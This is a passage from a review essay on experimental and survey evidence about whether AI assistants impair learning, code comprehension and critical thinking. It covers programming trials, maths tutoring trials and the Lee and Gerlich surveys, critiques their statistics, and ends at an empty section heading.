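The agent users scored about 4 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher, so the experiment detected no difference. Balepur and colleagues think two effects cancelled out. In their statistical model, starting from a more accurate game raised the agent users' scores by about 18 points, and poorer comprehension lowered them by about 20. Neither effect explains the remaining 6 points or so, which could easily be due to chance. Among students whose first versions of the game were equally accurate, the agent users did worse at extending them.

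This last comparison is weaker than it looks. Nearly everyone who used the agent scored well on the first task, whatever their ability, while among chatbot users the better programmers scored higher. Adjusting for the first score can therefore match a weak programmer who used the agent with a strong one who used the chatbot, and the strong one would extend the code better in any case. Balepur and colleagues also adjust for the web-skills quiz, but 12 multiple-choice questions probably capture only part of a person's ability. Randomization supports the unadjusted result, which is a tie. A supervisor may reasonably care most about that result, since better starting code is a real benefit of using an agent.

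The agent levelled accuracy scores on the first game, so the web-skills quiz predicted them only among chatbot users, but it predicted comprehension in both groups. This is direct evidence that output becomes a poor guide to skill when an agent helps to produce it. A supervisor who wants to know which new students can program would learn little from their finished code, and more from spending ten minutes asking them about it.

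### Knowing one's own code and learning a skill

Balepur and colleagues distinguish understanding, which is being able to reason about and work with one's own code, from learning, which is gaining a skill that carries over to other code. A student could forget the game's code and still have become a better JavaScript programmer, or could study the agent's code closely without getting better at writing other programs.

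The experiment measured the first of these, not skill formation. Balepur and colleagues drew the web-skills quiz from a pool with two questions per topic so that a later study could test the same students on the unused questions, but this study had no second test. Its effect of more than 0.80 therefore shouldn't count as a replication of the 0.74 in the Trio experiment, where the quiz covered a library that participants might use again in other programs.

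An ML researcher needs both. Before submitting a paper, a doctoral student has to know whether their pipeline selected features before or after splitting the data. If an agent wrote the pipeline and the student can't explain what the selection function does, they are unlikely to find a leak in it. The experiment is fairly direct evidence about that situation, although its students were building a game and could see at once whether it worked. It is much weaker evidence about whether the same student could build a sound pipeline next year.

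### Recall two days later

Graham Lee asked what the Trio participants would have remembered a day or a week later. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this question for a different task. The researchers gave first-year students at the University of New South Wales three short C programming exercises, each a program with one function missing. The analysis covers 29 students who had ChatGPT and 26 who had Google search with its AI features switched off. Everyone had 30 minutes.

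The ChatGPT group scored 89% on automated tests and the search group scored 69% (g = 1.24). The ChatGPT group also finished faster, taking about 16 minutes on average, compared with 24 for the search group. Both groups spent four minutes on the first and easiest exercise, but on the third the search group took 11.4 minutes and the ChatGPT group took 5.9. Three people in the ChatGPT group finished the third exercise in under a minute.

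Immediately afterwards, the students answered ten open questions without seeing their code. Some questions were about general programming concepts and others about details of their own solutions. Three markers graded the answers without knowing which group each student was in.

| | ChatGPT | Search | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall straight after the exercises | 41% | 53% | 0.71 |
| Recall 48 hours later | 39% | 52% | 0.77 |

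The gap therefore stayed about the same over the two days. Immediately after the exercises, 85% of the search group could accurately give a line of their own code, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. Two days later, 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users could recall none of their code, compared with one person in the search group.

The delayed test is less demanding than it sounds. The students answered the same ten questions both times, and they knew that a follow-up was coming. Answering questions from memory is good practice, so the first quiz probably slowed forgetting in both groups. The quiz also tested recall of only one session's material, and nobody had to write a new function without help. The delayed test makes it less likely that the gap in the Trio result would have vanished overnight, but it doesn't show what happens over months.

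Time complicates the comparison. The search group spent about half as long again with the material, which might be the whole reason they remembered more. Bergh and colleagues decided not to adjust for it, on the sound ground that the shorter time was a consequence of having ChatGPT. (The same objection applies to adjusting for initial accuracy in the web-game experiment.)

Their figures allow a rough test of Goedecke's argument that people who work faster can learn more in total, even if they learn less from each task. The ChatGPT group recalled 77% as much as the search group (41 divided by 53), so it would have to complete 1.29 times as many exercises in the same period to learn as much. Its pace would allow 1.47 times as many, which supports Goedecke if the students knew none of the answers beforehand. But the quiz included general concepts that some students must have known already. If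 they could have answered 20% of it before they began, the session added 21 points for the ChatGPT group and 33 for the search group, and the ChatGPT group would need to complete 1.57 times as many exercises, which is more than its pace allows. The two groups would learn the same amount if prior knowledge were about 15%, so we can't tell from these data whether Goedecke is right. The calculation also assumes that people who finish early go on to another exercise, when they might just stop.

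As in the Trio experiment, students used the assistant in different ways. Fifteen of the 29 pasted the instructions into ChatGPT and accepted its answer, while 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Bergh and colleagues had not planned to compare these groups, and the comparison would suffer from self-selection anyway. One further student asked ChatGPT for questions and hints instead of solutions. The exchange kept returning to the same points, and the student ran out of time before the third exercise and was excluded from the analysis.

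### Management consultants doing data science

Neither of these experiments involved data or models. The experiment closest to ML work is older, and its participants were not programmers. For *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a randomized trial in spring 2024 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. They gave consultants data-science tasks that went beyond their jobs, with or without GPT-4, and then asked everyone technical questions without it. Most of the researchers worked for BCG, and one worked for OpenAI, whose economic research team helped design the tasks.

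About 980 consultants signed up, 573 began and 487 completed both assigned tasks. More than 60% had never coded or knew only the basics. One group had 15 to 20 minutes of training in using ChatGPT for technical problems. The control group had similar training in using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Each consultant then received two of three tasks at random, with 90 minutes for each. For comparison, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI.

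In the coding task, consultants received two messy files about customers, orders and products. They had to write Python code that split combined columns, removed junk and missing values, joined the files, and found the five customers with the highest average cost over a certain period. The instructions explained how to clean the data, so the task was meant to test writing code rather than knowing the right procedure. Wiles and colleagues graded ten steps, weighted by difficulty. On average, the control group scored 63 percentage points below the data scientists, and the ChatGPT group scored 14 below. Just five people got the final answer right, all of them with ChatGPT.

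The statistics task tested consultants more on judging work than on producing it. They had to find the faults in a plan, of the kind an AI might write, for a model to predict whether a couple would take out a mortgage. They also interpreted plots of a model's errors and calculated probabilities for a story about a missing delivery truck. They were told not to paste the questions into ChatGPT. On this task, the control group scored 32 points below the data scientists, and the ChatGPT group scored 12 points below them.

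The prediction task was the most open-ended and the most like research. Consultants had to use a table of past international football matches to build a model of how predictable each match was and pick out the most surprising result. The task had no single correct answer, so Wiles and colleagues measured how far each submission was from the nearest one by a data scientist. The control group's submissions were 43 points away, and the ChatGPT group's were 26 points away. Even consultants who could already code and had ChatGPT were about 20 points away, although they came within about 5 points of the data scientists on the other two tasks.

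Wiles and colleagues designed all three tasks so that GPT-4 would get them wrong without the consultants' help. A 2026 coding agent could probably finish the coding task alone, so repeating the trial would require harder problems.

### What the consultants knew afterwards

The test without ChatGPT had five questions:

- how to filter rows of a table in Python
- the probability of getting three heads in three coin tosses
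- whether it is true that rescaling the data does not affect algorithms based on distance (it is false)
- which techniques can fill in missing values in a column of categories
- which category of prediction problem an example belongs to

The two groups did about equally well. The differences ranged from 7.5 points in favour of the control group to 4.9 points in favour of the ChatGPT group, and none was statistically significant at the 5% level. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the consultants retained little or no knowledge after losing the tool. On this view, ChatGPT is like an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that gives strength only while someone wears it.

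The data support a narrower conclusion. The survey beforehand asked consultants to rate their own coding skills but did not test their knowledge, so equal scores afterwards could mean that neither group learned anything or that both learned the same amount, since the control group also had training and up to three hours of practice. The test had only five questions, and 91% of the control group got the coin question right, which left almost no room for improvement. People were kept from using ChatGPT only by an instruction, and Shen and Tamkin's pilots show how unreliable that can be.

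Unlike the Trio experiment, the trial also found no loss. On the Python question, which 35% of the control group answered correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 8 points in each direction. A gap of 0.74 standard deviations would be about 35 points on that question. A single question is a noisy measure and would show only part of such a gap, but even a third of it would fall outside the interval.

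One possible reason is that the tasks were too hard for the consultants without ChatGPT to learn much from attempting them. Members of the Trio control group mostly finished their tasks and fixed their own mistakes along the way. The BCG control group spent about 80 minutes on Python with little prior experience and had no correct answers at the end. If so, people learn most from working unaided when the task is just within their reach, and a supervisor who takes AI away from a complete beginner may achieve nothing by it.

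There is one hint of a loss further down in the results. Because Wiles and colleagues assigned the tasks at random, it is possible to compare people who had just practised prediction with people who had not. On one of the three machine-learning questions, practice without ChatGPT went with better answers, and practice with ChatGPT did not:

| | Did not do the prediction task | Did the prediction task |
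|---|---|---|
| Control group | 68% correct | 83% correct |
| ChatGPT group | 74% correct | 68% correct |

One would expect this result if doing the work by hand builds knowledge and delegating it doesn't. But it comes from one question out of five, and results on another machine-learning question tended in the opposite direction. The published figures imply a p-value of about 0.016 for the contrast, or about 0.08 after correcting for five comparisons. The evidence is too weak to rely on now, but the contrast is worth testing again with a longer exam.

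The ChatGPT group also became worse at judging the tool. After the tasks, both groups estimated how likely GPT-4 was to solve seven problems. GPT-4 could not solve four of them, such as choosing the best move in a game of noughts and crosses, and the ChatGPT group's estimates for those four were 5 to 10 points higher than the control group's. Three hours of success with the assistant, plus training in how to use it, apparently led people to trust it too much. For someone who will later have to check AI-written analyses, this may be a bigger problem than forgetting how to filter a table.

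Although the trial involved no deep learning, its tasks included cleaning data, spotting a faulty analysis plan and building a first predictive model, all of which junior ML researchers do in their early months. The consultants were less like junior researchers. They had other careers and no particular reason to remember how they did the tasks, whereas a doctoral student meets the same problems every week and has to build on the answers.

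### Averages over many studies

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, searched four databases for studies that compared programming with and without AI, and pooled their results. For learning, they found ten studies with 1,069 participants, which gave 11 estimates of the effect on exam scores. The search closed in early December 2025, before any of the 2026 experiments described so far, and the BCG trial is not among the studies they pooled.

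To pool the studies, the analyst first divides each study's difference between groups by the standard deviation of its scores, so that a 20-point test and a 100-point exam are on the same scale. The result here is Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a slight correction for small samples. The analyst then averages the results, giving more weight to studies with more precise estimates. Maier and colleagues used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs between settings and estimates both the average effect and how much effects vary around it.

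The average effect across the ten studies was g = 0.14 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47, so it could easily be zero. But this average combines how well students did with AI and how well they did without it. In three studies, students who had learned with AI could also use it in the exam, and the effect was 0.76 (0.24 to 1.28). The other seven barred AI from the exam, so only they tested whether students had learned, and their effect was close to zero at −0.06 (−0.36 to 0.24).

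The average of −0.06 does not refute the Trio experiment, in which the AI group scored 0.74 standard deviations lower, because settings differ too much for the average to be a good guide to any one of them. Maier and colleagues estimate the variance of the true effects at 0.25, and the exam rule accounts for about 45% of it. This leaves a variance of about 0.14, or a standard deviation of 0.37. If the true effects follow a bell curve, 95% of settings in which the exam bars AI would have an effect between about −0.85 and 0.7. That range includes a loss as large as the one in the Trio experiment, as well as substantial gains. The near-zero average could come from many studies with no effect, or from a mix of studies in which AI help hurt learning and studies in which it helped people learn.

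The average can't confirm the Trio finding for the same reason. But it is evidence against the stronger claim that AI help reliably does great harm to learning wherever people use it. If that were true, the average effect in the studies with AI-free exams should have been well below zero.

The underlying studies also vary in quality. Maier and colleagues rated six of the 11 learning estimates as having a high or critical risk of bias. They describe four of the ten studies as experiments, but in their table they treat six as randomized trials. Most of the studies took place in courses, some at secondary schools, and most lasted less than ten weeks. Researchers disagree about what individual studies found. In 2023, Kazemitabaar and colleagues had beginners learn Python with or without Codex, an early code generator from OpenAI. Bergh and colleagues appear to mean this experiment when they write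 that AI help improved performance without significantly affecting retention, either immediately or a week later, but Balepur and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that such tools harm learning.

Some studies do report gains. Bergh and colleagues mention one in which beginners using ChatGPT scored higher on computational thinking than a control group, and another in which students who worked with an AI agent achieved more than students in an ordinary online group. These results show gains in skill only if the students took the tests without AI. The supervised trial in Fan's review did test participants without AI, and it found a gain in their scores.

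The losses in the Trio and C experiments came from single sessions with a test straight afterwards, while most of the pooled studies followed courses. Maier and colleagues found no sign that the length of a study changed the effect, but ten studies had little chance of detecting such a difference. Results from courses could plausibly look better because a student who pastes an answer in week three has lectures, other exercises and revision to make up for it before an exam in week twelve, and a strong reason to use them. A junior researcher has no such exam and may never return to pasted code once it works, so the course results are probably too reassuring for people who learn on the job.

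## Experiments that vary the kind of help

The programming experiments don't show whether all AI help reduces learning or only help that gives a finished answer. Most of the evidence on this comes from outside programming. The participants were mainly school pupils, undergraduates and online volunteers, who worked on school mathematics, reading passages, essays or logic puzzles for 15 to 90 minutes at a time. The results apply to ML researchers only if people learn from practice in much the same way whatever the subject.

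### A tutor that withholds the answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised on set problems, then sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the pupils' grades. Each class practised with course books only, with GPT-4 in a plain chat window, or with a version of GPT-4 that gave hints.

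One problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The plain version had the problem and an instruction to follow the pupil's wishes carefully, so a pupil who asked for the answer usually got one. The hint-giving version also had the correct answer (2x − 3y + 13 = 0) and teachers' notes on likely mistakes. Its instructions were to ask for the pupil's work first, reveal as little as possible, and never give the full solution. A pupil who didn't know how to start would get a question about the slopes of parallel lines.

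| | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without help (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Course books only | 28 | 32 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 42 (48% higher) | 27 (17% lower) |
| Hint-giving GPT-4 | 65 (127% higher) | 32 (1% lower) |

The 17% loss here is a share of the control group's score, equal to about 5 points out of 100, or 0.2 standard deviations. Most coverage also gave 17% for the Trio experiment, but the loss there was nearly four times as large in standard deviations.

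Bastani and colleagues detected no loss among pupils who had hints, but that doesn't prove that hints are safe. The figures in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, imply a 95% confidence interval from a 9% loss to a 7% gain, so the hints could still have done half as much harm as the plain version of the tutor. The exam also came straight after practice, so it couldn't show any later effects. The hints produced no detectable gain on the exam either, although these pupils had individual help and scored more than twice as high in practice as pupils with only books. They believed that the tutor had improved their exam results, and pupils with the plain version didn't notice that they had done worse.

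The two versions also differed in accuracy, which makes it harder to credit the hints alone. Plain GPT-4 was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers, whereas the other version worked from the teachers' solutions. Pupils who used plain GPT-4 might have done badly on the exam because they had learned wrong methods from it. Bastani and colleagues tested this by matching each exam problem to its practice problem. GPT-4's logical errors lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on scores for the matching exam problems. Its arithmetic errors, which pupils should have been able to catch, lowered practice scores about as much as its logical errors did. The researchers conclude that pupils were copying, and the chat logs support this, since the most common message to plain GPT-4 was a request for the answer. But errors may still account for part of the harm,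 because in the same analysis the estimated exam loss on problems that GPT-4 always got right is only 3.5 points and could be due to chance.

### Answers that are always right

A more recent set of three trials largely removes the problem of wrong answers. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 online volunteers and gave about half of them GPT-5 in a sidebar. The solution to each problem was already loaded, so they could get it just by typing "answer?" After 5 to 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Two trials used fractions, such as (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10), and the third used reading passages from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test.

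| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control | d | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first trial overstates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but the AI group could meet that bar by copying the AI's answers. The control group lost 26% of its members and the AI group only 3%, so the people left in the control group were stronger. In the second trial, the researchers screened people with an unaided test at the start instead, and the effect fell by more than half. The better estimate for fractions is −0.20, which matches the effect of plain GPT-4 in the Turkish school. Wrong answers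 from the AI can't explain this loss.

Liu and colleagues measured giving up by how often people pressed a "skip" button. They had told participants that wrong answers carried no penalty, so they treat a skip as a decision not to try. In all three trials, extra skips account for about half of the gap in problems solved, though in the second trial the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to expect all problems to go that fast, and that people who never work alone don't find out what they can do. A simpler explanation is that people who copied the answers to the practice problems skip the harder fractions because they can't do them. The trials cannot distinguish between these explanations.

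The distinction matters for research because a student who abandons a failing experiment after ten minutes will not learn why it failed. But these volunteers earned about three dollars whether they tried or not, and a doctoral student whose thesis depends on an experiment has much more reason to keep going.

At the end of the second trial, AI users reported how they had used the assistant.

| Reported use | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
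|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group (no AI) | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, and the whole loss seems to come from people who asked for answers, but self-selection could explain this difference. People who ignored the assistant worked without AI, just as the control group did, but scored 12 points higher, presumably because they were better at fractions or more conscientious to begin with. That advantage is as large as the 11-point gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers. The groups had scored about the same on the initial test, but its three easy problems would have missed many differences in ability. Liu and colleagues warn that the difference between asking for hints and asking for answers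 may not be causal.

### An experiment that found a gain

AI help does not always lower unaided scores. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a 2024 mathematics experiment with 274 participants. People who had help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 2% for people who had no help. The help was prepared for a tutoring system. Ordinary chatbots are a harder test of whether people learn with AI help, because users can have them do the whole task.

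In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) ran an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay of about 500 words. Half had an ordinary ChatGPT account with GPT-4o, and the others had web search and the college library. Supervisors watched both groups. Everyone then took a short multiple-choice test without AI. About a week later, they took a longer test and wrote a second essay, again without AI.

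The students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test (0.27 standard deviations) and 5.1 points higher a week later. Their second essays were clearer and more relevant, although the improvement in overall quality could be due to chance. About two thirds of the students allowed AI used ChatGPT. If permission made no difference to the rest, the effect on those who used it was about 0.40 standard deviations (0.27 / 0.67).

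The gains are uncertain. The first test had only five questions, and the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 13 points. Students in the AI group were also more likely to break the rules during that test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to a third of the first gain. The later result is probably more reliable. It also contrasts with the C programming experiment, in which a loss persisted for two days. Contractor and Reyes cite two other experiments with delayed tests, and both found gains of 0.41 standard deviations. One is the trial by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, which other researchers have interpreted less favourably.

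Incentives alone don't seem to explain why these students gained while Liu's volunteers lost. The students had a reason to learn, because they earned a lottery ticket for every correct test answer, and the volunteers had none. But the Turkish pupils' exam counted toward their grades, and those with plain GPT-4 still lost.

The relation between the task and the test explains the results better. The maths pupils and Liu's volunteers were tested, without AI, on exactly what the AI had just been doing for them, so they missed practice whenever they copied an answer. At Middlebury, ChatGPT could write the essay, but the test was on the topic. Students with and without AI spent about 33 minutes on the session, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. By doing some of the writing, the AI left them more time for work that was more useful for this test.

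If this is right, students who had ChatGPT draft their essays should still have learned some facts, and they seem to have. They scored 0.33 standard deviations above the control group on the first test, compared with 0.44 for students who mainly worked with ChatGPT in other ways, such as asking it to explain concepts. A week later the figures were 0.19 and 0.29, neither clearly different from zero. The students who had ChatGPT draft for them wrote essays half a standard deviation better than the control group's while they had access to it, but no better once they didn't. Students chose how to use ChatGPT, so self-selection affects these comparisons too.

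Contractor and Reyes found a similar pattern when they compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments. The average effect on unaided tests was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, and the losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice in the learner's place. They noticed this pattern after seeing the results, and the experiments also differed in subject, age group and other ways.

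The students' academic strength may be part of the explanation. Middlebury's students were strong academically, and the gain was close to zero for the quarter with the lowest grades or entrance-test scores. ML doctoral students' academic records are probably more like those of the students who gained.

Junior researchers do both kinds of learning. When they read up on an unfamiliar method, they are in much the same position as the Middlebury students, and an assistant that explains the paper may well help. But when a training run fails, finding out why is itself the skill they need to practise. An assistant that supplies the diagnosis takes away that practice, as GPT-5 did for people learning fractions.

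### Assigning the tool and assigning its use

Researchers can also change how people use AI by charging for help. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 online volunteers with university degrees solve puzzles that involved putting six objects in order from five clues. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, with or without help for 20 minutes, then alone again for about 8 minutes. The "AI" was a simple simulation that revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object per request. One group had no help. For the others, the researchers randomly set the price of each request at 0.10 or 0.18 of a point, and each solved puzzle earned one point (15 cents).

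In the last phase, all three groups were equally accurate, but people who had used the cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had no help and 87 for those who had been charged the higher price. This suggests that a small price can preserve most of the practice. The evidence is thin, though. The cheap-help group made twice as many requests on average as the higher-price group, but that could be chance, and 33 of the 82 people with access to help never asked for any. Wu and colleagues also excluded eight people whose account of their AI use didn't match the logs, which could have made the groups less comparable.

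They also report that people who spent more of the middle phase thinking before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made no difference. This finding is the most relevant to a student's habits, but the researchers did not assign thinking time at random, so people who enjoy logic puzzles may both think longer and improve faster.

The same limit applies to the other experiments, including those with programmers.

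| Experiment | What the researchers assigned at random | What participants chose |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Plain GPT-4, hint-giving GPT-4 or books | What to ask, and how far to think about the reply |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5 with solutions, or no AI | Answers, hints or no use |
| Contractor and Reyes | Permission to use AI, or none | Whether to use it, and for explaining or drafting |
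| Wu and colleagues | Cheap help, dearer help or none | When and how often to ask |
| Shen and Tamkin (Trio) | A chat assistant, or no AI | Any of the six patterns of use |
| Balepur and colleagues (web game) | A coding agent or a syntax chatbot | How to prompt, and how closely to read the code |

The web-game experiment is the only one here that assigned programmers to different kinds of AI help. Students given the more limited help did better, but only on questions about their own code.

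Experiments that randomize tools show a research group what to expect on average when it chooses a tool for its students. But none of these experiments can show whether a student who already has a full assistant would protect their learning by asking it for hints, because none randomized the division of mental work (A in Fan's notation). Researchers could get closer to an answer by telling a random half of the users to request only explanations and then checking the logs, although some people would ignore the instruction.

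Two other trials in Fan's review weaken the case for hints as a general remedy. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, Alsaiari and colleagues found that students who received direct feedback from an AI had about three times the odds of revising their work, compared with those who received only prompts to reflect. Combining the two worked best. More revision doesn't necessarily mean more learning, but a beginner who doesn't know what to do with a question gains little from it. Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise writing empathic messages while an AI judged and guided their attempts, and their skill rose by almost a full standard deviation. A student who has found a suspicious score could similarly write down a diagnosis and then ask the assistant to criticise it.

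### The companies' learning modes

AI companies now offer something close to the hint-giving tutor. OpenAI has a study mode in ChatGPT, Google has Guided Learning in Gemini, and Anthropic has a learning mode in Claude. All three respond to a problem with questions, hints and checks of understanding rather than an immediate solution. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also has a learning style in which it writes most of a program and leaves marked gaps for the user to fill.

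The main argument for such modes is that ordinary chatbots can do harm. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a research review published by a company that sells AI to schools, warns that general-purpose chatbots without this kind of structure can harm critical thinking. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that any particular learning mode works.

The Turkish trial only partly supports learning modes. Its tutor was given a correct solution to every problem and a teacher's list of likely mistakes, whereas a general learning mode has to generate both. Current models would do this far better in school mathematics than GPT-4 did, but a student with a strange loss curve may have a problem that nobody has solved. The pupils also couldn't switch to a plain chatbot, because their laptops showed only the tutor and staff watched the room. Someone using a learning mode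 at work can turn it off when a deadline approaches. For this reason, Liu and colleagues call assistants that teach by questioning a "band-aid", though they still consider them worth testing.

None of the experiments described here tested the companies' modes on programmers, and it is unclear whether any others have. The nearest evidence is a trial by Bassner and colleagues, which Contractor and Reyes include in their comparison. It tested ChatGPT and Iris, a tutor for university programming exercises that gives hints instead of full solutions. Judging by the order of the estimates in the comparison, both tools had effects on unaided scores between −0.19 standard deviations and zero, and Iris did no better than ChatGPT. This is a reason to doubt that withholding solutions alone makes programmers learn more.

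A research group could supply some of what a general learning mode lacks. A supervisor could plant a leak in a working pipeline, give the assistant the solution and a list of likely wrong guesses, and ask a new student to find the leak using only the assistant's hints. This would come close to the conditions of the Turkish trial. It would work only for exercises, because in live research the supervisor doesn't have the solution either.

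## Surveys of critical thinking among AI users

Most experiments so far have lasted no more than a few hours and used tasks the researchers chose. Surveys can cover what people do with AI in their own jobs, including how much of the thinking they leave to it. Two surveys from 2025 found that people who rely more on AI report less critical thinking, but neither tested anyone's skill.

### What office workers said about their own tasks

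*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Six of the seven researchers worked for Microsoft. Each participant described three real tasks, if possible one in which they had used AI to create something, one to find information and one to get advice. This produced 936 usable examples. In one, a nurse had ChatGPT write a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetics and checked it against her hospital's guidelines.

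Lee and colleagues took their definition of critical thinking from Bloom's taxonomy, a 1950s classification of what students should learn to do. Its six levels are recalling facts, understanding them, applying them to new problems, analysing, combining ideas and evaluating. Participants first read examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of some code. For each task, they then answered a yes-or-no question about whether they had thought critically, and explained why.

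Respondents said they had thought critically in 59% of the tasks. The definition of critical thinking was broad enough to include rewording a prompt or making sure that code runs without an error. A pipeline that leaks test data can also run without an error, so these answers don't show that respondents checked the right thing.

Lee and colleagues then used a logistic regression, which models how each factor shifts the odds of a yes (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no). The factors included three kinds of confidence, which participants had rated from 1 to 5 for each task. The others were the type of task and the person's age, gender, occupation, general trust in AI and tendency to reflect on their work. They gave each participant a separate baseline because one person's three answers tend to be alike. The last column of the table shows how each coefficient would change a 60%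 chance of a yes.

| Factor | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | A 60% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the AI can do the task (one point higher) | −0.69 | 0.50 | 43% |
| Confidence in doing it oneself (one point higher) | +0.26 | 1.30 | 66% |
| Confidence in evaluating the AI's output (one point higher) | +0.31 | 1.36 | 67% |
| Tendency to reflect on one's work (one standard deviation higher) | +0.52 | 1.68 | 72% |

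Of the three confidence results, the one for confidence in the AI has the strongest statistical support (p < 0.001). The other two are only just significant after a correction for testing many factors (p = 0.026 and p = 0.046). Whether people reported critical thinking was related to how well they expected the AI to do the particular task, but not to their general trust in AI. Lee and colleagues point out that these results don't establish causation.

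### From doing the work to checking it

Participants also compared the effort of each kind of thinking with and without AI. They reported less effort with AI in 69% to 79% of cases for the first five levels of Bloom's taxonomy, but in only 55% of cases for evaluation. Evaluation took more effort with AI in 16% of cases, compared with 4% or 5% for the other levels.

Their explanations describe three shifts in where the effort goes. The first is from gathering information to verifying it. A lawyer who asked ChatGPT for relevant laws found that it made up material to support his argument, so he had to check everything by hand. The second is from solving a problem to fitting the AI's solution into one's own work. One participant found that adapting generated code to existing code took more effort than writing the code would have. The third is from doing a task to supervising it, which Lee and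 colleagues call stewardship. The person decides what to ask for, corrects the AI when it goes off course, and remains responsible for the result.

Less effort need not mean worse thinking. Lee and colleagues give four possible meanings for a report of less effort:

- The person thinks as critically as before, with the AI's support.
- The person has passed the critical thinking to the AI.
- The person thinks less critically overall.
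- The person has confused an easier task with easier critical thinking.

Only the second and third are grounds for concern, and the survey data cannot separate them from the others. Lee and colleagues noticed the fourth mostly when participants were happy with the AI's answer. Effort also falls as skill grows, since an experienced researcher may spot a leak at a glance. Not checking is sometimes sensible, for example when the AI only corrects spelling. Judging whether people were thinking badly would require knowing how many of the AI's mistakes they missed, and the survey did not collect the AI's output.

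Learners may miss out on practice even when their thinking is sound. Of the 319 participants, 116 said they thought critically to avoid bad outcomes, and only 13 mentioned building their skills. One of the 13, who had asked ChatGPT about a problem in some code, made sure to understand the answer well enough to "do it by myself next time".

### Gerlich's correlation

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, makes the stronger claim that AI use may erode critical thinking itself. He surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom, recruited mainly through social media, and interviewed 50 of them. Nearly half the sample said they had a doctorate, so it does not represent the British public.

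Respondents to Gerlich's questionnaire reported how often they use AI tools to find information or solve problems. Five questions were meant to measure cognitive offloading, but they are about search engines, smartphones and looking things up online. Another eight measured critical thinking, for instance through how often people compare information from several sources. Gerlich names the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a test with realistic problems to work through, as one basis for these questions, but the published questionnaire contains no such problems. In all eight questions, people rate their own habits or confidence. Four of the eight are about information from AI tools, so people who distrust AI could score highly on them and also use it less.

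Gerlich found a negative correlation between AI use and critical thinking, but he gives two values, −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another. The second doesn't fit the rest of the paper, because it would mean that AI use alone accounts for 46% of the variation in critical-thinking scores, while his regression, which includes AI use and several other factors, accounts for only 24%. The −0.49 is therefore the safer figure, although in the text he gives almost the same number (−0.494) for the single question about evaluating sources.

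He also claims that cognitive offloading mediates the relationship, meaning that AI use leads people to offload more, which weakens their critical thinking. His mediation analysis splits the total association into a part that runs through offloading and a part that doesn't. The total was −0.42, of which −0.25, or about 60%, ran through offloading.

The split depends on the assumed order of events. The table that reports the −0.68 correlation also gives correlations of 0.72 between AI use and offloading and −0.75 between offloading and critical thinking. If AI use leads to offloading and offloading weakens critical thinking, about 57% of the association runs through offloading, calculated from these three correlations. If the order is reversed, with weak critical thinking leading to offloading and offloading leading to AI use, the share is 53%, so the data fit both orders about equally well.

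In *Correction* (September 2025), Gerlich replaced a table that had duplicated the one before it, and stated that his conclusions were unaffected. The new table's figures for education still match those in the earlier table, although one table covers critical-thinking scores and the other covers how often people do things that require deep thought. Two different measures are very unlikely to give identical figures. The earlier table is also supposed to show that critical thinking differs with AI use, but it has no row for AI use. Gerlich offers the data on request, so other researchers could check these points. Until someone does, the original paper is weak support even for the correlation.

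### Other explanations

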